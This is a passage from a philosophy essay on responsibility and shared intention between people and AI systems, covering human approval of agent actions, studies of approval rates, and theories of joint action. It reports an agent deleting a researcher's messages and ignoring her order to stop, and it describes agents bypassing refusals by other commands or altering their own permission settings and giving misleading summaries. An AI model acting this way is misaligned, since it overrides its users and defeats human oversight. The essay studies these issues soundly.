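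The power to refuse can fail for technical reasons. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An agent might also get around a refusal by reaching the same result with a different command, so Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. The designers of PegasusAI Studio make agents ask before writing to certain files because an agent that could change its own configuration might change which actions need permission.

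An employer can also make refusal impractical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system must not damage the overseer's career, as it might if her employer measured her by how many cases she cleared.

A person can be to blame for a decision without having power over the outcome. Suppose Nadia knowingly approves a fraudulent payment, unaware that the "refuse" button is broken and the money would have gone anyway. She could not have prevented the payment, so on Frankfurt's account of guidance she did not guide it. Yet she seems blameworthy for approving it. Frankfurt himself argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt* (2011), Di Nucci contends that this argument is incompatible with the guidance account. Whether or not he is right, it makes sense to blame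 Nadia for her decision without claiming that she controlled the money.

### Two approvers

A human approver guides an AI system only if the approver's refusals depend on what the system proposes. Similarly, a driver who brakes at random is not guiding the car, however good the brakes are.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 980 are sound and 20 are harmful. Two approvers each accept 98 per cent of the sound proposals, but the first accepts 95 per cent of the harmful ones and the second only 10 per cent.

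| | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted, out of 980 | 960 | 960 |
| Harmful proposals accepted, out of 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Overall approval rate | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| Harmful share of what she accepts | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The first approver lets through 19 harmful proposals and the second lets through 2, but their overall approval rates differ by less than two percentage points. An employer who looked only at those rates could easily think the two approvers were equally careful.

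The first approver refuses 21 proposals, only one of which is harmful. Refusing 21 at random would have stopped 0.4 harmful ones on average, so her judgement adds very little. Her refusals reduce the share of proposals that are harmful from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

The first approver resembles Bishop's assistant, who holds the patient's wires together and lets through whatever impulse arrives. Like him, she could stop anything, but she has little effect on what gets through. The second approver bases her decisions on the proposals she sees, so she has real control over whether harmful actions take place, though little over what the system proposes.

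If both approvers have Nadia's job, each has paid every invoice they approved. The first has paid 19 harmful invoices, much as the careless director has made a contract with terms she never read.

### How people approve in practice

The best-known figures on approvers come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of its coding agent's permission requests. This figure alone is little evidence of how carefully users check, because a perfect approver would also accept nearly all the requests if nearly all of them were safe.

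A better test is to plant harmful requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. By then, they were accepting harmful proposals at the same rate as the first approver in the example.

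Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The figures omit how often the testers refused safe commands, which is needed to measure how selective they were. But the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

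Other people have done better with fewer requests. Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its task and 7 went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary ones and 40 per cent of the others. They were fairly selective, though less so than the second approver. Some of the extra approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 per cent of these participants did. More worryingly, 35 per cent let it read private messages that it did not need for its task.

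Developers who carefully review an agent's code may not review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, which was not significantly different. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code carefully would not reveal the problem.

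Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports, so it cannot establish how often developers in general do this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time.

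Studies of AI advice measure whether people can tell good proposals from bad ones, though the arrangement is slightly different because the person who receives the advice also carries out the decision. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when physicians had been right unaided and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 65 per cent of the time.

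Judges sometimes receive algorithmic advice about whether a defendant will reoffend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study in which judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendations. Frequent disagreement with a system is therefore not enough to show that someone is overseeing it well, since they may be rejecting sound recommendations.

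Most of this evidence comes from simulations, tests or people's own reports. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and theoretical argument, and is only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems in their ordinary work. The exact figures may not apply to Nadia's office, where she knows the suppliers and would have to explain a missing £400.

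### Approval on a misleading summary

Suppose the system's request reads "Pay the carpenter, £400", but the account number belongs to a fraudster. If the system knows this, Nadia is in the same position as the clerk whose manager told him that a key would print the order. She intentionally approves a payment but does not intentionally pay a fraudster, and the system has used her to pay him. If the system copied the number from a forged invoice, the forger has deceived them both. Nadia's role is the same in both cases, but the system has lied only in the first. People who deny that AI systems are agents would say that she paid the fraudster by mistake.

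The case is different if the summary is accurate but the system then does something else. If Nadia approves £400 for the carpenter and the system sends £4,000 to someone else, her approval does not cover that payment, and she has not made it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees reported that he approved an action expecting one thing and the agent did another. To know who did what, one would have to find out whether he had misunderstood the request or the agent had departed from it.

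A true summary can also mislead. "Remove unused records" might accurately describe a command that deletes a theatre's list of former donors. Showing Nadia the command would help only if she could understand it. If she can't, whoever designed the system to ask for her approval in that form bears much of the responsibility for what she fails to notice.

Approvers may also take the wrong things as signs that a proposal is sound. Physicians were more likely to accept the language model's advice when it came with a supporting citation, whether or not the advice was right. With a citation, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without one, and physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. A well-written summary could easily have a similar effect on Nadia.

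One of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted agents to explain clearly what they had changed before asking for approval. This would be useful, but the explanation would come from the same system that made the proposal. An approver is safer with some evidence that the system did not write, such as a diff, which is an automatically generated list of the lines changed in a file. Nadia could similarly compare the account number with the one on the carpenter's last invoice. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review, though perhaps only because careful people do both.

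### Approval in advance

People who tire of approving each action can approve many at once. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

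For attribution, a standing approval works like the authority an investor gives his proxy. Suppose Nadia lets the system pay any invoice under £500 from a list of regular suppliers. When it pays the carpenter overnight, she has paid him, although she does not know about it until morning. If it pays someone not on the list, she has not authorised that payment.

The boundary is less clear when a rule permits more than its author had in mind. A developer might let an agent run any Python program because he is tired of approving each one. The agent can then use a program to delete his database, but he has not authorised the deletion. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may just be tired of being asked.

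Yan tested whether people set better limits in advance, when they have time to think. The 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the simulated day. They then approved 67 per cent of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent for participants who had set no rules and decided on everything. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead, only 15 were allowed automatically by an "allow" rule.

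It is unclear why setting rules would make people more permissive, though perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risks. The comparison is also imperfect, because those who set rules were asked only about actions they had not already allowed or forbidden, and Yan later recruited extra participants for that group alone. Still, those who set rules felt no less in control than the others, which is another reason not to rely on people's sense of control.

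A user who has approved everything in advance can keep some control by watching the agent and interrupting it. The Decoder reports that, in a study by Anthropic, new users let the coding agent run without approval requests in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to Wu and colleagues, the same research found that experienced users do so more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. These users no longer decide on each action and are more like Frankfurt's driver.

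Watching an agent and intervening works better against some dangers than others. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A misunderstanding usually takes time to do damage, so someone watching can correct it, whereas a command that deletes a database may finish before that person has read it.

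### Blame and meaningful control

An approver who fails to stop something harmful is an obvious person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. If Nadia's employer sent her a thousand proposals a day and counted how many she cleared, it would be unfair to treat the 19 harmful ones she let through as simply her mistake.

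But not everyone who approves something harmful is a crumple zone. If Nadia had ten proposals a day, clear information and an employer who welcomed refusals, she could hardly complain about being blamed for not looking. Whether Elish's description applies depends on how much control the approver had, so the first question is whether she was ready to intervene. Blaming the employer also doesn't necessarily excuse the approver, just as Omar's guilt doesn't excuse Stringer.

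Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for it.

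The theatre has a reason not to pay fraudulent invoices. With the second approver, its payments respond to this reason because she stops most of the fraudulent ones. With the first approver, they hardly respond to it unless the system itself avoids proposing such payments. Tracking therefore applies to the whole arrangement, not just the approver. A system with good automatic checks might satisfy it without any approver.

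This makes tracking useful for designers, but it has the same limitation as the sensitivity condition. Like Peacocke's neurophysiologist, an AI system with aims of its own might respond perfectly to people's reasons only because it had decided to. A defender could reply that the tracking and tracing conditions are meant to establish when people have enough control to be responsible for a system, not which agent performed an action. The tracing condition also requires someone to understand the system, and a person who understood this one would know that it could choose not to cooperate.

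Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security because people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. He says these policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms and shift responsibility from the institutions that choose the algorithms to the people who operate them. His experiments with Yiling Chen support part of this argument. According to *Man and machine*, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations still made significantly less accurate predictions than the algorithm did.

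The testers' approval of dangerous commands also supports Green's argument, but some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. The same review reports that some judges do better than the algorithm's recommendations. Yan's participants blocked about 60 per cent of the unnecessary actions when they decided on each one. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's exercise kept it out of a real project. People can catch a system's mistakes, at least when they have relevant knowledge and not too many proposals to consider. This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but not Green's complaint that institutions rely on it without checking whether it works.

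*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) also criticises policies for treating oversight as a procedure to follow, when it is supposed to bring in human discretion and moral judgement. Nadia might have to decide whether to pay a late invoice from a struggling carpenter before a larger one from a big supplier, and no checklist would settle that. But nobody can exercise this kind of judgement hundreds of times a day, so acting on the criticism would mean asking for her approval much less often. It may be better to ask her to approve plans than single commands, since Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that its coding agent presents.

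Green proposes that institutions should have to show that oversight will work before they rely on it. Testing whether approvers provide effective oversight need not be difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong. An employer could also mix a few harmful proposals into Nadia's ordinary work, with payments disabled, and count how many she refused. If she approved nearly all of them, the employer would know, before losing any money, that her approval was not protecting the theatre.

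## Shared intention as another description of mediated outcomes

Nadia and the accounting system may both have paid the carpenter without intending to do anything together. But some results come about because two agents intend to act together. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, it would be odd to say that one of them acted and the other completed the action. If the neurophysiologist and his patient can act together in this way, her arm's rising may be something they did jointly, rather than an action of hers that came about in a deviant way.

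Acting together takes more than behaviour that happens to fit. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue beside a stranger. All three keep roughly the same pace, avoid bumping into one another and know what the others are doing, but only the friends are walking together. Bratman's explanation is that the friends share an intention. He tries to build shared intention out of individuals' ordinary intentions, and he considers only small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor.

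### Bratman's conditions

Suppose you and I are going to New York together. On Bratman's account, seven conditions are jointly sufficient for this:

1. Each of us intends that we go to New York.
2. Each intends that we go partly by way of the other's intention that we go.
3. Each intends that our subplans mesh, which means that we could carry out both your detailed plans and mine.
4. Each is at least slightly disposed to help the other if help is needed.
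5. Each keeps this intention only as long as the other does.
6. Each responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep the trip on course.
7. All of this is common knowledge between us.

The second condition excludes what Bratman calls the mafia case. If I plan to bundle you into a car, I intend that we go, but I do not intend your intention to play any part. The third excludes trickery, such as relying on your intention to go to New York but planning to fool you into taking the train when you want to drive. The sixth distinguishes us from two soldiers fighting to the death, who also respond closely to each other, but not for the sake of anything they are doing together.

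The stranger on Fifth Avenue might fail nearly all these conditions. Perhaps he wants to stop the friends, and walks peacefully beside them only because he can't. He expects all three to reach the end of the street, but he does not intend it, so he would do nothing to help if one of the friends fell.

The first condition would make the account circular if "we go" already meant that we go as a shared intentional activity. Bratman replies that one can often describe the activity neutrally, for example by saying that the friends and the stranger are all walking down the street together. The other conditions then distinguish shared intentional walking from walking that is not shared in this sense.

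### Can I intend what you must decide?

Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, raises an objection to the first condition. He distinguishes intentions from goals. A scholar who knows she can't hold both a fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year can still aim to win both, because other people will decide which she gets. But she can't rationally plan to hold both. An intention settles a question, so people can intend only what is up to them.

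Suppose we are about to lift a sofa. If I intend that we lift it, I seem to have settled that you will lift your end, which is for you to decide. But if I leave that to you, I have not settled whether we will lift it. It seems we can't both settle the same question.

Bratman replies that my intention can settle the question by way of yours. Suppose we both know that each of us intends that we lift the sofa, that each will keep this intention only while knowing that the other has it, and that we will lift the sofa if and only if we both intend to. My intention then helps to sustain yours, which leads you to lift your end, and the reverse is also true. Each of us therefore has some control over the result without taking the decision away from the other. In a footnote, Velleman accepts that Bratman has refuted the objection. He adds only that intentions about what "we" will do are not enough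 to solve the problem unless they also depend on each other.

The reply requires me to predict what you will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* compares this to intending to sunbathe because one can count on the weather. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, asks whether one can form such an intention without compromising the other person's autonomy. But if I predict that you will lift your end because you have decided to, I am not treating you like the weather. You can still change your mind, and if you do, I will have to change my plan.

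Velleman's own solution is that two people can literally share one intention, because an intention doesn't have to be in anyone's head. A man who announces that he is going for a walk may do so partly to avoid having said something false. His statement then brings about what it describes, which Velleman thinks is enough to make it an intention. When two people tell each other "I will if you will", their words can combine into a single statement that leads them both to act.

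However, such an exchange may not commit anyone to anything. In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) imagines two people who each intend to shoot the other if the other intends to shoot, though neither has yet resolved to shoot.

### Joint commitment and acting on another's intention

In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) denies that a shared intention consists of individual intentions at all. In one example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, each privately decides to go only halfway but says nothing. When someone asks how far they are going, Olive says that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true, although neither of them still personally intends to get there.

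On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", roughly meaning that they must act together as a single agent with that intention would. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and none of them can cancel it alone. Each therefore owes it to the others to do his or her part. If two people are walking to the shops together and one says halfway that she is going no further, the other can rebuke her in a way that a passer-by cannot.

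Bratman thinks such obligations are common but not essential. Two singers might perform a duet after telling each other that neither is obliged to continue. Gilbert replies that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. This defends her account, but an obligation that both singers reject explains little about what they are doing.

Roth agrees with Gilbert that partners have special commitments to each other, but he explains them by claiming that one person can act directly on another's intention. If I decide on Monday to go shopping on Tuesday, I can go on Tuesday without deciding again. Roth thinks the same can happen between people. When a stranger at the scene of an accident tells me to call an ambulance, I may call one without weighing the reasons for myself. I intend to call it, but the stranger settled that I would. The stranger must communicate the intention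 to me and have the authority to settle what I do. I may have granted this authority, though Roth suggests that people may sometimes have it simply because they are social beings.

### The patient and the neurophysiologist agree

Suppose the patient has a severed motor nerve. She and the neurophysiologist agree that she will signal an angle by intending her arm to rise that far, and that whenever she does, he will stimulate the nerve to raise it by that angle. She signals 20 degrees, he reads the signal, and her arm rises 20 degrees.

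They meet Bratman's conditions. Each intends that they raise her arm, partly through the other's intention. Her choice of angle fits with his choice of current, each would stop if the other gave up, and neither is hiding anything. But in Peacocke's original case, the patient intends only to raise her own arm and may not know that the neurophysiologist exists. The neurophysiologist completes a plan that does not include him. Peacocke's case is therefore not a joint action that philosophers have misdescribed, and the neurophysiologist's good will could not make it a joint action.

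According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ludwig holds that a joint action requires a single event with more than one agent. On this view, "we raised my arm" is true after the agreement only if the patient does something herself. If Bishop is right that intending is not an act, merely having an intention is not enough. But the agreement gives her something to do, since she can now call up the intention in order to signal to the neurophysiologist, much as Pears's child sends an impulse. If she does, they raised her arm. If she has forgotten the agreement and tries to raise her arm as she used to, he alone raised it, even though he kept his word.

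"I raised my arm" does not follow from "we raised my arm". As Roth observes, soldiers can surround a fortress together although none of them surrounds it alone. The agreement also does not change the result of the two-way test, because the neurophysiologist, like the pledged helper, can still break his word. The patient therefore has not performed the basic action of raising her arm. She also has not raised it by signalling, just as she would not have raised it by asking a friend to lift it.

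| Case | "We raised my arm" | "I raised my arm" |
|---|---|---|
| Peacocke's original case | False | False |
| They agree, and she signals to him | True | False |
| They agree, but she forgets and tries to raise it alone | False | False |
| They agree that he will only hold the wires together | True | True |

In the last row, the patient moves her own arm and the assistant knowingly does his part, so both descriptions seem true. Whether two people acted together is therefore a separate question from whether one of them performed a basic action.

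The theories of shared intention mostly address only the first of these questions. They have the same implication for the patient who signals, but Bratman's and Gilbert's differ if she silently changes her mind. Suppose she and the neurophysiologist have arranged for her arm to rise at noon, and he will not check her brain again. At one minute to noon she decides against it but says nothing. Gilbert's account implies that they still share the intention, because she cannot cancel a joint commitment alone. Bratman's implies that they no longer share it, because she has stopped intending that they raise her arm. Bratman's account seems better for deciding who raised the arm, but Gilbert's explains why the neurophysiologist could fairly say that she should have told him.

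Roth's account offers the most support for "I raised my arm". Peacocke's neurophysiologist decides for himself to produce the movement. He could not act directly on the patient's intention, because she did not intend him to do anything. If they have agreed that he will stimulate her nerve, she does intend him to do it, and he might do it without making his own decision. The decision would then be hers. But Roth allows that someone who acts on another's intention can still override it, and that he intends the action too. The stranger at the accident settled that I would call an ambulance but did not call one. Similarly, the patient may have settled that the neurophysiologist would raise her arm but not have raised it herself.

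She can still do other things through him. If her raised arm counts as a bid at an auction, she has made the bid, because he was acting for her, as a proxy does.

### Writing a program with an AI system

Ines, who runs a bakery, is writing a program with an AI coding agent. She writes the part that reads her recipes, and the agent writes the part that calculates how much flour to order. We can ask whether they meet each of Bratman's conditions.

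The first requires the agent to intend that *they* write the program. Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiments are at most evidence that a coding model intends to do its own work. Suppose Ines forgets to write her half. An agent that delivers its own half and stops does not seem to intend that they finish the program. An agent that quietly writes her half as well may intend that the program exist, but not that they write it. Reminding her or offering to help is better evidence that the agent intends that they write it.

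It may be Ines who fails the second condition. If she would be just as happy to download a finished program, she does not intend that this one come about through the agent's intention. And if she believes that the agent has no intentions, she can hardly intend that they play a part.

The third condition is easier to meet. If Ines records flour in kilograms and the agent has assumed pounds, each must treat this as a problem to solve rather than work around the other. They have a chance to do this if the agent shows her a plan first. An agent that accepted her units but secretly converted everything back would be like the traveller who tricks his friend onto the train.

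Most coding agents would also meet the fourth condition, since they are built to help. Ines meets it if she is willing to supply a missing file. The fifth condition requires the agent to give up if she does. The agent that kept deleting a researcher's messages after she told it to stop would fail it. If Ines's agent refuses to continue and she turns to a different one, she has not failed the condition, because she no longer intends to write the program with the first.

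They plainly respond to each other, since each changes the code in light of what the other has written. But a spelling checker also responds to everything a writer types, so meeting the sixth condition shows little unless the first is also met. The seventh condition, common knowledge, is harder to meet. If Ines doubts that the agent always does what it claims, as most people in Salerno and colleagues' survey did, she does not know what it intends, so they lack common knowledge even if the agent is honest.

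Even if Ines and the agent met all seven conditions, they would not be quite like two friends on a walk, because she can tell the agent what to do. Bratman sets aside groups in which one member has authority over another. If they failed some of the conditions, they might still be partners, since Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient and allows that there may be several ways to share an intention.

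*Intentional joint agency* (2013) gives a good reason to look for weaker conditions. Accounts of shared intention usually require sophisticated thoughts about other minds, yet young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they can have such thoughts. The paper therefore proposes a "lite" notion of shared intention. An AI agent might likewise be a partner without understanding much about Ines's mind. But the comparison with children supports relaxing only what each partner must think about the other. Children who build a tower together still want to build it, whereas it is disputed whether the agent wants anything.

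One could go further and make the conditions asymmetric, so that Ines has to meet all of them and the agent only some. Such an account should at least require the agent to pursue the joint result and to treat Ines's contribution as part of it. Requiring only that the agent help, adapt its plans and respond to what she does seems too weak. A satellite navigation system finds a new route when the driver misses a turning, and its directions fit the roads he chooses, but he and the device have not literally driven to Leeds together. One can test whether a given agent meets the stronger requirements, for example by seeing what it does when Ines forgets her part.

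Recent arguments against attributing minds to language models affect the theories differently. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are right that these models' words are meaningless, an agent that replies "Sure, let's write it" has not expressed readiness to do anything. So it could not enter the kind of joint commitment Gilbert describes or contribute to the spoken intention Velleman describes. Bratman's account does not depend on speech, but it assumes that partners are under rational pressure to make their plans consistent and to find means to their ends. If language models think only by association, as Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) suggest, it is doubtful that they are under any such pressure.

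Gilbert's account also gives a reason to deny that the agent is a partner even if it has intentions. Suppose Ines loses interest and closes her laptop without a word. A human partner could complain that she had no right to drop the project alone, but few people would think she owed the agent an explanation. If partners must have an obligation to each other to do their parts, Ines and the agent were never partners. Those who side with Bratman about the duet can accept that Ines owed the agent nothing and still say the two were writing the program together.

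### Could the pair be a single agent?

One might say that two agents formed a group that acted, rather than that they acted together. Philip Pettit, drawing on his work with Christian List, argues that some groups have minds of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with three colleagues who must decide whether to take a train from the airport. They agree that they should take it if and only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough.

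| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the conclusion, they will reject the train even though a majority accepts each reason for taking it. If they vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, the group is consistent, but it decides to take a train that every member thinks the group should not take. Pettit infers that a group that reasons this way can have judgements its members lack. One objection is that the members may keep the group consistent because each of them intends to, in which case their own minds fully explain the group's judgements.

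Two people can produce this result by dividing up the questions. Suppose the patient decides whether a movement would be useful and the neurophysiologist decides whether it would be safe. She thinks that raising her arm would be useful but dangerous, while he thinks it would be safe but pointless. By their rule, they should raise it, although each of them would have left it down. They cannot produce this result by majority vote, because a majority of two is both of them. If they accept all three reasons by vote, each of them accepts all three and therefore the conclusion.

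A single decision of this sort does not make the patient and neurophysiologist a group agent. On Pettit's account, the group's past judgements must also constrain its later ones. Bratman argues similarly that something can have intentions only if it has a fairly rich and coherent set of other attitudes, and two people who have agreed about one arm share too few. Buckareff denies that Plum and his manipulators form a collective agent partly because they had no jointly agreed goals, but that reason does not apply to the patient and neurophysiologist, who have agreed on one. If they worked together for years and kept to what they had decided, they might come closer to being a group agent.

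Even then, belonging to a group agent is different from acting together. The Encyclopedia describes a physics student whose research the United States funds to win the space race. She is part of the country that is trying to win, but she cares only about her career. Similarly, a company could act through a subagent that belongs to it but shares no intention with the others who work there.

### Joint actions can also go astray

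A shared intention can cause the result two people intended without their bringing it about intentionally. Suppose the patient signals 20 degrees, and the responsibility so unnerves the neurophysiologist that his hand jerks against the controls and happens to raise her arm by 20 degrees. Their shared intention caused the matching movement, but they did not raise her arm intentionally. Alternatively, a second neurophysiologist might read her signal and stimulate the nerve before her partner can. The causal chain then passes through someone outside the agreement, and Peacocke's problem arises again for the pair.

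Bratman's conditions do not solve this problem and were not meant to. He says he presupposes the right connection between each person's intentions and that person's own actions. Explaining when two people have acted together therefore already requires an account of deviance.

Calling a result joint also does not determine who is responsible for it. If the patient's arm knocks over a lamp that only the neurophysiologist could see, they knocked it over together, but only he should have prevented it. Bratman allows that one participant can coerce another, so they might still have acted together if he had threatened to leave her paralysed unless she took part, but only she would have an excuse. If the program Ines wrote with the AI agent orders ten tonnes of flour, writing it together does not in itself make her half to blame. She may be fully to blame for failing to check the order, whether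 or not an AI agent can be to blame for anything.
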